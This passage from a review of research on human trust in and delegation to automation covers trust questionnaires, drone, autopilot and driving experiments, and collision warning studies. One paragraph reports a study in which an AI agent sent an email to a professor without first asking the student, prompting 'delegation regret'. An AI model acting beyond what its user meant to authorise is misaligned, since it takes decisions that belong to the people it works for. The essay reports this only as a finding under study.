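Among participants who started with 2 ships, average trust was almost the same with 2 ships (3.20) as with 15 (3.21), while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. This suggests that people turned to the aid because they had become less confident in themselves, not because they trusted it more. In a statistical model that included all of these factors, the number of ships and self-confidence each predicted use of the aid, while trust and perceived difficulty did not.

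The difference between people's trust in the aid and their self-confidence explained only about 10% of the variation in use, possibly because everyone had to try the aid before choosing. As Patton notes, this differs from cases such as self-driving cars, where people who distrust the automation may never switch it on. Self-confidence was also only loosely related to how well people did by hand (a correlation of 0.34), so people who rely on it to decide may use the aid too much or too little.

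Skill may also affect how people change their use of automation over time. In a driving-simulator experiment, 16 people followed a lead car and could switch on automation that controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering. They started each drive with 500 points and lost 2 for errors such as drifting out of lane, 50 for hitting another vehicle and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. For about the first 50 seconds, people used reliable and unreliable automation about equally. By the end of the drive, they had used the automation that controlled both speed and steering for 68% of the time when it was reliable and 32% when it was unreliable.

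The three highest scorers used the unreliable version of this automation for 19% of the drive, compared with 55% for the two lowest scorers. In three of the four conditions, the highest scorers also switched automation on and off more often. Better drivers may have been quicker to spot poor automation. But these groups are tiny. Their scores also came from the same drives, so the lowest scorers may have scored badly because they used poor automation rather than because they were less skilled to begin with.

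### Paying to take control

Most experiments don't measure the burden of manual control, but *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) gave it a fixed value. The 400 online participants worked with a simulated drone that searched for targets at one of two locations. One location might have more targets but worse weather, which made the search more likely to fail. Participants could let the drone choose the location or give up three points to choose it themselves.

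Taking control deducted 3 points, so it was worthwhile only if the participant's choice was worth, on average, over 3 points more than the drone's. Suppose the drone picks a location worth an expected 4 points and the participant prefers one worth 6. Taking over would gain 2 points but lose 3, so the participant should leave the drone in control even though it has made the worse choice.

The drones differed in capability and risk tolerance. The more capable drones always succeeded in clear weather and succeeded 66% of the time in thunderstorms. The less capable ones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Participants saw the results of five searches and then made similar decisions about mapping and firefighting, without seeing the outcomes.

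People delegated more to drones they considered capable. Their decisions also depended on the drone's apparent intentions. When participants thought the drone was inclined to take risks, those who preferred the riskier option delegated more and those who preferred the safer option delegated less. Overall trust alone predicted these decisions less well than a model that also included the drone's perceived ability and intentions. For example, an operator might trust a survey boat to steer accurately but take over because it passes closer to other vessels than they would like.

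Xie and colleagues told half the participants that another person, not a robot, would control the drone. These participants reported more trust but did not delegate significantly more often. A difference in trust between two groups is therefore not enough to predict a difference in delegation.

The participants received $3 each, and those with high scores could win another $10. Points and small prizes let researchers compare people's choices with the best available choice, but they do not show how people behave when someone could get hurt. An operator who could injure a kayaker has much less reason to hand over a tedious task than a participant who can lose only points, so the share of participants who delegate in a laboratory is a poor guide to how many people would do so at sea or on the road. Fear may also affect how quickly people intervene.

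Experiments are better at identifying causes. If the experimenter sets the machine's reliability and randomly assigns people to different versions, differences in the groups' behavior probably come from the machine. The experimenter also knows how good the machine is on each task, which is hard to establish for a system in everyday use. Erlei and Gadiraju, for example, fixed the accuracy of a simulated AI separately for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Their 240 participants completed 7,200 trials in total.

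### An autopilot that avoids threats by itself

In the experiments described above, people chose whether to use the automation. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) instead compared two autopilots that needed different amounts of intervention. The 28 participants sat in an aircraft simulator and acted as intelligence analysts, not pilots, identifying ships along a coast. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within range of their weapons.

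One autopilot followed a fixed search pattern, and participants had to redirect it around enemy ships. The other avoided the ships by itself. It planned a route and then adjusted the controls with a method called a control barrier function. Let *h* measure how far the aircraft is outside a danger zone, with *h* = 0 at the edge. The autopilot must satisfy:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

In the usual form of this method, *α*(*h*) is zero at the edge and increases with distance from it. The aircraft can approach quickly from far away, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer and never cross the edge. At each moment, the software looks for the smallest change to the planned controls that satisfies this condition for every enemy ship.

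When there were few ships, the aircraft suffered little damage with either autopilot. When there were more and faster ships, damage rose with the basic autopilot but usually stayed low with the one that avoided threats. Missions took longer with the threat-avoiding autopilot, but its results were more consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combined damage and mission time, the middle half of its scores spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 for the basic autopilot.

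When the danger zones left no safe route, the autopilot flew into one without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant redirected it. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe the failures to redirect it as overreliance. But the participants had not chosen this autopilot, and they were busy identifying ships. Leaving the autopilot in control may have been the right policy on average, because it usually prevented damage, but intervening was the better choice once the map showed the aircraft heading into a danger zone.

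Agbeyibor and colleagues also conclude that, when there were many ships, participants were less aware of the situation with the more capable autopilot. The evidence for this is weak, because participants answered a different question with each autopilot. With the basic autopilot, about 70% correctly said how many red targets had appeared. With the more capable one, 44% correctly said which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may have been a harder question. Eye tracking found no significant difference in how much participants looked at the display.

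Participants who experienced a failure said they trusted the autopilot less afterwards. Most participants said that in real life they would let it handle general navigation but would be reluctant to rely on it near enemy ships. This is an example of the functional specificity that Lee and See describe.

### Delegating to AI agents

An operator may have to decide whether to let a machine act before seeing what it will do, or whether to follow a suggestion they have already seen. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both decisions in the same people in *AI, Take the Wheel*. In 24 quiz matches, 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents and made 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to adopt a suggested answer.

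In one part of the game, a moderator read out clues and any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering in this part for the rest of the game. If they left it unmuted, it could answer before they knew what it would say. In one match, an AI agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

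Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have scored if it had muted its AI teammates at other times. Eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting than they would have by leaving the AI players active throughout. However, 73% of the muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, and 18% came earlier, by about ten questions on average. Late muting resembles over-delegation, and early muting resembles under-delegation. But the ideal moment assumes perfect knowledge of every later question, so a team that waited for a few mistakes before muting an AI player may have been sensibly gathering evidence.

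In the other part of the game, the human players agreed on their own answer before seeing answers from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores. They then chose a final answer. This is closer to taking advice from an aircraft's collision avoidance system than to letting a boat steer itself. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.7% of opportunities and let a wrong one mislead them in 1.5%. The AI agents' confidence scores helped little when humans and AI disagreed, because picking an answer by confidence did about as well as chance.

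Mistakes were much more common when one AI agent agreed with the team's wrong first answer. Teams then failed to adopt a correct answer from the other agent 60.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But the figure covers only cases where the agreeing agent was wrong. Agreement from a second source is often good evidence, so a team could sensibly give it weight and still make these mistakes.

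People can also regret delegating a task that the machine did well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can work with files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The students' trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 for emailing a professor and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task.

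All 20 students were concerned that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the content was adequate or good. One had told it to send the email once it was written but still wanted to check it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". Unlike over-delegation, it concerns what the person authorised, not whether the machine was likely to do better. The email task was also rated lowest for success (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so the quality of the agent's work may explain some of the drop in trust.

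## Does trust drive behaviour? Questionnaires and experiments that change trust

### What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure how much people trust a machine by asking them. In the most cited questionnaire, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), people rate how far they agree with 12 statements on a seven-point scale. The version in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* includes "The automated decision aid is deceptive", "I am wary of the automated decision aid" and "The automated decision aid is dependable". Five of the 12 express distrust. Researchers can score these separately, or reverse their scores and combine all 12 into a single number.

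*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 studies that tried to match people's trust to a system's abilities. Sixteen used the Jian scale, and the rest used many other scales, single questions or measures of behaviour. Researchers still adapt the Jian scale. For example, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measures trust in chatbots with four items based on that scale and on a newer short questionnaire.

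These instruments measure different things. Muir and Moray's questions for the pasteurisation plant mostly concern performance, such as how far people can predict the machine's behaviour from moment to moment. The Jian scale also covers deception, integrity and familiarity, which have little to do with whether a pump controller will work. The simplest instrument is a slider from no trust to complete trust. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people used all three to rate their trust in an aid that helped them recognise pictures. The table gives their average scores out of 100 at the end of the experiment.

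| Reliability of the aid | Slider | Jian scale | Muir and Moray's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| 80% | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| 90% | 82 | 65 | 72 |

Each person used an aid at only one reliability level. Average trust differs between the 70% and 80% groups by 17 points on the slider but by less than 4 on the Jian scale. A researcher who had only the Jian scores might conclude that people trusted the more reliable aid hardly any more.

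The scores are also not percentages, so a score of 65 for an aid that is right 90% of the time does not mean that people trust it too little. The usual test of calibration compares people's ratings of a good system with their ratings of a worse one. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people can pass this test by rating the good system higher and still overrate both.

Trust ratings can also reflect qualities that have little to do with performance. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people trusted a robot more when a larger share of its remarks expressed empathy, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 on two trust scales. Their ratings depended more on the tone of the conversation than on success at the task. The researchers tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so chance may have inflated some of them.

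### Do people who trust more also delegate more?

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews experiments that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, meaning whether they used it or agreed with its advice. The average correlation across people was low. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's thesis, puts it at 0.15, which means that differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in dependence.

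The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from the pasteurisation plant experiment, which had only six operators. The other experiment in the same paper, also with six operators, gave −0.16. With so few people, a measured correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.97. The largest samples in the review, of 360 people, gave 0.30 for a less automated system and 0.09 for a more automated one.

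Trust can affect people's decisions even when trust ratings correlate only weakly with behaviour across people. Under the delegation rule, someone whose trust is far above the threshold behaves just like someone slightly above it, and the threshold varies with workload and self-confidence. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may express as much trust as another's 6. Each of these weakens the correlation, even if everyone would delegate less after losing trust.

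Reliability has a clearer effect. When experimenters made automation more reliable, people trusted it more and depended on it more, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Someone who tests an improved autopilot with only a questionnaire could therefore overestimate how much more people will use it. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with changes in behaviour.

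Patton also cites three studies in which trust statistically accounted for some of the effect of reliability on dependence. This fits the idea that reliability increases trust, which then leads people to use the machine. But a more reliable machine may also change how hard the task feels or how often people check the machine's work. If those changes affect both trust and use, the analysis can attribute effects to trust that trust did not cause.

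Trust may be more closely related to how people watch a machine than to whether they use it. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and eye movements towards the automation, so people with more trust tended to look at it less. That average comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six operators. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three further experiments and found the same pattern for trust based on the machine's performance, but not for trust based on how the machine works or why its designers built it.

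However, people who look away from automation don't necessarily trust it. Patton describes a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people looked at the automation less as their workload rose, even though their trust in it fell.

### The study of 17 army aviators

Ranes and colleagues measured several ways of using automation in the same 17 US Army aviators, who had an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials in which they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any of these jobs to automation, which was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. At the start, they filled in a questionnaire about their general inclination to trust technology, and after every trial they completed the Jian scale.

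Aviators saw a prompt to use the automation if performance on a job fell below a set level. Ranes and colleagues measured delegation (use without a prompt), compliance with prompts, and how long the automation was engaged. Neither the Jian scale nor the questionnaire on inclination to trust technology significantly predicted any of these measures, although aviators who were more inclined to trust technology gave higher ratings on the Jian scale.

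How often the aviators delegated depended heavily on the job. Out of 68 opportunities for each job, they delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were more likely to comply with prompts when they reported a higher workload. They used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, perhaps because five minutes was too short to notice the difference or because even 70% reliability seemed good enough.

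With only 17 aviators, a simple correlation across people has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about four times out of five. A study would need roughly 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. The repeated trials add some information about changes within each aviator, but they do not increase the sample for comparisons between aviators. The results are therefore evidence against a very strong link between trust and use, but they are compatible with no link, the weak one that Patton and Wickens found, or a moderate one.

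People can rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking an expert. Anyone predicting the students' choice from a trust questionnaire alone would have been wrong.

### Why one study found correlations above 0.8

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between people's trust in an AI and their acceptance of its advice. Two groups of 30 members of the public answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

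Srinivasan and Thomason kept only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They pooled these cases across people and grouped them by each person's latest trust rating. They then calculated the share of advice accepted at each trust level and correlated those shares with trust level.

This averaging hides most of the variation in people's choices. Suppose that acceptance rises steadily from 30% at a trust level of 0 to 70% at a level of 10, with equally many decisions at each level. The 11 averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But people still accept 30% of the advice at the lowest trust level and reject 30% at the highest, so the correlation across single decisions is only 0.25. Both figures are correct, but the first describes how average behaviour changes with trust, and the second describes how well trust predicts what a person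 will do next.

The same kind of check can be made on real data from the doctors. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Across single decisions, these differences correspond to correlations between trust and behaviour of at most about 0.28 and 0.25, however many decisions were in each group. Using all 11 trust levels would probably raise these figures somewhat, but they would stay far below 0.8.

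Averaging therefore explains much of the gap between this study and the review, but their results are still not directly comparable. The correlations in the review compare people, and often use each person's behaviour over a whole session, which is an average. Srinivasan and Thomason instead measured trust immediately before each decision and left out cases where the person and the AI already agreed. Their participants also had no second task. These conditions should make the effect of trust easier to see in their study.

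Even a strong pattern in the pooled data does not establish its cause. A doctor who knows a disease well may both trust the AI less and reject more of its advice. That doctor would add many rejections at low trust levels even if their own trust never changed. Asking people to rate their trust does not seem to have affected their behaviour much, since people who were never asked switched to the AI's answer about as often (49.9% of the time) as people who were (48.6%).

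Srinivasan and Thomason regard very high and very low trust as biases that impair people's judgement. But a person who simply accepts more of an AI's advice will accept more wrong advice and reject less correct advice, even if they are no worse at telling correct advice from wrong. Whether high trust does harm depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree.

### How trust changes from one moment to the next

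A correlation between trust and behaviour also does not show which causes the other. Trust may lead people to depend on a machine, but Patton notes that Sheridan suggested the reverse in 1989, that people may come to trust a machine because they depend on it and want to trust it. Experimenters can help to settle this by changing people's trust and checking whether their behaviour changes too. But they can change trust only indirectly, through what the machine does or what people learn about it, and either change might affect behaviour in ways that don't involve trust.

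The picture-recognition experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* had 40 trials. On each one, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and marked their trust on the slider. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

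Reacting more strongly to failure than to success can be rational. Suppose an aid has been right in eight of ten trials, and a person's trust equals that success rate of 80%. One more success raises the rate to 82%, but one more failure lowers it to 73%. Failures of a mostly reliable machine are rarer, so each one is more informative. However, the participants were not simply tracking the success rate, because their adjustments did not differ significantly between aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable.

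Participants' trust also depended on how the advice affected their own answers. Trust fell by 5.0 points when a wrong recommendation led them to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they ignored it and were right, although the aid was equally wrong in both cases. Trust rose by 1.9 points when correct advice led them to correct a mistake, but by 1.2 when they already had the right answer. An operator might likewise lose little trust in a survey boat after a bad turn that happens to end safely, and so keep delegating to a machine that needs closer supervision.

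The experiment showed that success and failure change trust ratings. The analysis covered only those ratings, so it leaves open whether the changes altered later decisions.

The same limit applies to two driving-simulator experiments on trust before and after takeovers. In the first, 31 people repeatedly rated their trust on a short version of the Jian scale while a car drove itself along a motorway. Trust generally rose while the car drove without problems. It dipped when the car first asked the driver to take over, then recovered. It fell again after a second request and did not recover in the short time left. A malfunction that ended in a safe stop lowered average trust from 5.7 to 5.1 out of 7, but it was back at 5.7 by the next rating.

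The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation beforehand would prevent this drop. Drivers who knew why a malfunction might happen, and had practised one, showed no significant loss of trust after it, while drivers without this preparation did. But these groups had only 12 and 11 people, and a significant drop in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differed. Both experiments found changes in trust ratings, but neither reported whether drivers with less trust watched the road more or took over sooner.

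### Changing what people know about the machine

Körber, Baseler and Bengler found that drivers behaved differently depending on how an automated car was introduced to them. Forty people drove a simulated motorway for 17 minutes while doing another task. Some had read an introduction that stressed the benefits of automated driving, and the others had read one that included what could go wrong. Drivers could choose whether to take over in two situations, and had to take over in a third to avoid a collision.

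*Human Factors Research*, a summary by the driving-simulator maker Realtime Technologies, reports that drivers who had read only about the benefits looked at the road less and at the other task more. When the car signalled them to take over, they took 1.15 seconds longer to do so, and 30% of them crashed, while nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, six of 20 drivers crashed in one and none of 20 in the other. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time.

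The introductions therefore affected both attention and intervention, but trust may not have been the only reason. Drivers who have just read about failures may know better what to look for, or feel that the experimenters expect them to be careful. When the same text changes all of these at once, trust ratings cannot show which of them affected behaviour. Patton cites a cleaner comparison by Bowden and colleagues (2021), who changed how reliable people believed the automation was while keeping its actual reliability the same. Trust and dependence both rose when people believed it was more reliable.

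In the driving experiment, the group that had read about possible failures also took control on their own initiative about 2.5 times as often, and some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. Whether the warning improved the drivers' decisions overall depends on how much harm an unnecessary takeover does, as in the intervention rule.

### Cues against overtrust

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tried to correct over-delegation as it happened. Participants flew a simulated drone over roads and checked photographs for potholes. At each checkpoint they could leave the inspection to the drone or do it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time in a storm that began after six checkpoints. Manual inspections in the storm were right more than 85% of the time on average, so people who wanted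 accurate results should have taken over.

An on-screen indicator showed the drop in reliability throughout. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of extra cue or to no extra cue. The cue appeared if they kept choosing automatic inspection when manual inspection would have been better.

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
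|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people inspected manually only slightly more often in the storm, and the increase was not statistically significant. All four groups with cues switched to manual inspection significantly more often in the storm. The written message, which told participants that their choice might not be a good idea, had the largest effect. The group that received it also distinguished potholes from sound road better than the group without a cue. It had the highest share of correct results too, but the five groups did not differ significantly on that measure.

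Participants' behaviour clearly changed, but Okamura and Yamada inferred trust in the drone from participants' choices instead of asking about it. A person who switches to manual inspection after reading the message may have lost trust in the drone, or may simply be following advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a well-timed message can reduce over-delegation, but it cannot show that the message worked by changing trust.

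The analysis covered only 116 of the 194 participants, in groups of 18 to 29, because the other 78 flew off course and did not inspect enough checkpoints. Losing so many people can undo the balance that random assignment creates. Automatic inspection was also faster, and participants had a time limit, so some who kept using it in the storm may have knowingly given up accuracy to finish more of the route.

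The method also requires the machine to identify when the person would do better. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's reliability themselves and designed the photographs so that people could judge them fairly well. The software on a survey boat would have to estimate both its own chance of handling the next ferry and the operator's. If those estimates were accurate, a request to take over before the operator chose might help more than a prompt to reconsider the choice afterwards.

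### Adapting the machine to its user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason changed the AI's behaviour according to the trust people had just reported. The AI added an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this first with the simulated AI and then with a real language model, Llama 3.1, which helped people with science questions. Thirty people used the adaptive version and 30 used an ordinary one.

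The adaptive version made people less likely to reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. When their trust was low, they rejected 44% of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer, compared with 65% in the ordinary version. When their trust was high, they accepted 42% of wrong advice, compared with 56%. Across both situations, the share of correct final answers rose from 58% to 68%.

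These percentages pool decisions from people who spent very different amounts of time at low or high trust. In the experiments with the simulated AI, most groups contained fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust decisions to analyse person by person. A few people could therefore have strongly influenced the result.

In these experiments, people's level of trust determined when they were shown explanations. The explanations could work without changing that trust, because they gave people arguments about the answer itself. When trust was high, a ten-second pause also made people less likely to accept wrong advice, so the reasons against an answer may have helped partly by slowing people down. When trust was low, a delay with a message that the AI was thinking made little difference, which suggests that the content of the supporting explanations mattered.

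Showing explanations only at selected moments generally helped more than showing them all the time, and constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. But as with the grocery robot that asked for help, nobody tested an AI that gave the same number of explanations at random moments, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from timing them according to people's trust.

The adaptive AI also needed a new trust rating after every problem, which an operator could hardly give while steering around ferries. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to estimate trust from the record of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The estimates from their five methods correlated with people's actual ratings at 0.25 to 0.51, and all five methods were poor at identifying the moments of very low or very high trust when the AI was supposed to adapt.

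## Laboratory experiments on collision warnings

A driver can believe a collision warning when it sounds but doubt that its silence means there is no danger, or the other way round. Trust questionnaires usually measure trust in the machine as a whole. Experiments on warning systems measure the two responses separately, so they can detect changes in behaviour that a single trust rating would miss.

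### What false alarms and misses should do

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance on silence implies that false alarms should reduce compliance, while misses should reduce reliance on silence and make people look for danger more often between alarms. In the strict form of this prediction, each kind of error affects only one of these responses.

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) describes two experiments with a total of 56 people. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with an automated aid. False alarms from an unreliable aid were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects are relatively independent.

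A later experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave a less clear-cut result. Misses affected only reliance on silence, but false alarms affected both compliance and reliance on silence, according to *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation that reviews this research (Schuler, 2024). People may have taken the false alarms as a sign that the aid was generally poor.

In these experiments, researchers inferred where people directed their attention from how well they did each task. But someone who tracks a target badly may be checking the aid or may find tracking hard. Sanchez (2006) made this criticism in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* and ran two experiments that recorded every time participants checked the aid.

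### A farm vehicle that warned of deer

Sanchez's participants operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. They could see ahead only while holding down the spacebar. When the collision avoidance system detected a deer, an indicator turned red and displayed an instruction to avoid it. Participants then had 15 seconds to steer around the deer by pressing the enter key.

Meanwhile, participants had to keep a small square from drifting to the edge of a box, which it could reach in little more than a second. Holding down the spacebar to look outside disabled the arrow keys that moved the square, so every look interrupted the tracking task. Each press showed when a person chose to check for deer instead of depending on the system.

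Participants lost one acre of their field for each collision and another for every 15 seconds the square spent at the edge. Obeying a false alarm also caused a collision, because the vehicle swerved into the object that had triggered the alarm. Sanchez designed the task this way so that a false alarm would carry the same penalty as a miss.

The system made 11 errors in 240 15-second periods, so it was 95.4% reliable. The false-alarm group experienced ten false alarms and then a miss, while the miss group experienced ten misses and then a false alarm. Participants knew only that the system was very reliable but not perfect.

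| | False-alarm group | Miss group |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms with a deer present | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 51 (98%) |
| Silent periods with no deer | 179 of 180 (99%) | 179 of 189 (95%) |

The scoring can be used to calculate when a check was worthwhile. A look outside lasted 0.87 seconds on average, so participants lost less than 0.06 of an acre per look, even if the square stayed at the edge throughout. For the false-alarm group, looking before obeying an alarm saved about 0.17 of an acre on average, because one alarm in six was false. For the miss group, looking during a silent period saved about 0.05 of an acre, which made it worthwhile if the square was near the centre at the time. Until the final error, the miss group gained nothing by checking alarms.

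The main experiment had 120 participants, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 65 to 75. As predicted, the false-alarm group checked more alarms and the miss group checked more often during silence. The type of error explained about a third of the variation in alarm checking that the other experimental factors did not explain, and about a sixth of the variation in checking during silence.

People needed time to learn these patterns. Among younger participants who encountered errors throughout the hour, fitted trend lines show that the share of the false-alarm group who checked during silent periods fell from 96% at the start to 22% half an hour later. In the miss group, it fell only from 83% to 65%. Differences in alarm checking took longer to appear. At the half-hour mark, about 77% of the false-alarm group and 58% of the miss group were checking each alarm, and the miss group then checked less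 and less.

Participants were slower to accept alarms than silence even when the system was perfect. In groups that saw no errors for the first half hour, more than half of the younger participants were still checking alarms at the end of it, while fewer than a third were checking silent periods. Sanchez suggests that alarms prompt more checking because they are more noticeable than silence. The training may also have contributed, since one of its nine alarms was false.

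Learning what to expect from the system had a drawback. Across both experiments, only 17 of 140 people (12%) caught the final error, although people caught 54% of the earlier errors. This does not prove that they had chosen badly, because the system had never made that kind of error during the main session, but it does show that people may be poor backups for unusual failures. For example, an operator used to a survey boat that brakes for floating weed may not be watching when the boat fails to detect a kayak.

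### Timing, age and farming experience

Sanchez also varied whether the errors came throughout the hour, only in the first half or only in the second half. Participants reported the least trust when the errors came in the second half, although the total number of errors was the same. Recent errors may have counted for more, or half an hour without errors may have raised expectations and made the later errors more disappointing. In either case, an operator's rating of a boat at the end of a shift may mostly reflect its last few encounters.

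Starting with a perfect system also seemed to help people learn what kind of errors to expect. About 12 minutes after errors began, the two groups of younger participants started to differ in how often they checked alarms. This took about 30 minutes when errors were present from the start. Sanchez suggests that participants who started with a perfect system adjusted faster because they already knew the system.

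Older participants checked alarms more often than younger ones did, but both groups checked about equally often when the system was silent. Yet the older participants reported more trust, except when the errors came in the second half, so a researcher who saw only the trust ratings would have expected them to check alarms less. Sanchez's main explanation for the extra checking is that they learned the system's error pattern more slowly, not that they disliked technology.

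The other experiment tested 20 young men who had operated tractors or combine harvesters. Sanchez compared them with the 20 younger participants in the main experiment who had seen the system make errors on the same schedule. The farmers checked alarms more, but their trust ratings and estimates of the system's reliability were no different. Sanchez suggests that they may have taken any error as a sign of a permanent fault, or been thinking of real, expensive collisions. But the farmers were also older, scored lower on several ability tests and used a different computer, so experience may not fully explain the difference.

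### Similar trust, opposite behaviour

In Sanchez's experiment, the group that experienced misses reported less trust than the group that experienced false alarms, but it also had more work to do. The system was silent for about three-quarters of the session, so catching misses required much more checking than catching false alarms. The two types of error can also differ in how noticeable they are, which makes it harder to tell whether people are reacting to the type of error or to how obvious it is.

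Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with the help of a collision avoidance aid. They made the aid's false alarms and misses equally noticeable. One of the researchers, Yamani (2025), describes four versions of the aid in a presentation, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. One version was perfect, and the other three were 70% reliable, with mostly false alarms, mostly misses or a mixture.

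People trusted all the unreliable aids less than the perfect one, and their trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid. False alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts, both on the Jian scale and on a second questionnaire that measured three bases of trust. But Jackson and colleagues found that people complied more with warnings from the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the aid prone to false alarms.

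People trusted the two aids about equally, but they followed the alarms of one and relied on the other to stay silent only when there was no danger. General trust therefore did not determine their behaviour. A researcher who knew only that a person's trust had fallen could not have predicted whether that person would start ignoring alarms or watching more closely between them.

Yamani reports a statistical analysis in which trust helped to explain how errors affected compliance, but not how they affected reliance on silence. A loss of general trust may therefore be one reason why people complied less with unreliable aids than with the perfect one, but it cannot explain why they treated two equally trusted aids so differently.

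Someone could trust an aid's alarms but not its silence, which would be an example of what Lee and See describe as functional specificity. Asking about alarms and silence separately might therefore predict behaviour better than a general questionnaire. The experiment is strong evidence against treating trust as a single quantity, but not against trust having any influence. The aids were also wrong about 30% of the time, a rate Yamani calls unrealistically high, so the effects could be smaller with better equipment.

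Trust ratings can also predict which people follow an aid's advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 42 people used an aid that advised them how to manoeuvre to avoid collisions. Trust correlated with compliance at 0.59 among those who saw the aid's confidence level and 0.67 among those who did not. People who complied more also manoeuvred more safely. These correlations are much higher than the average in Patton and Wickens's review, but because they compare people who used similar aids, they don't show how the same level of trust would affect behaviour if an aid made different kinds of errors.

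### When distrust spreads to another machine

When an operator supervises several machines, one machine's failures may affect how they treat the others. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, tested this with two simulated drones. Participants monitored both drones while managing a collision avoidance aid. The experiment compared 60% with 90% reliability, and false alarms with misses. A low-reliability drone made participants trust and use a perfectly reliable drone less.

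Researchers call this system-wide trust, meaning that people judge a group of devices together instead of each on its own record. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, note that earlier studies found the same tendency. However, distrust did not spread between separate components in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant, perhaps because two drones that look alike seem more closely related than a pump and a heater.

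Such caution can be reasonable when two boats run the same software, because a failure by one is evidence that the other may fail in the same way. But Jackson's reliable drone made no errors, so using it less was under-delegation if it would have done better than the participant. One bad boat out of three could therefore cause problems beyond its own errors, because the operator may also spend time manually controlling the two good ones.

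### Checking an alarm instead of obeying or ignoring it

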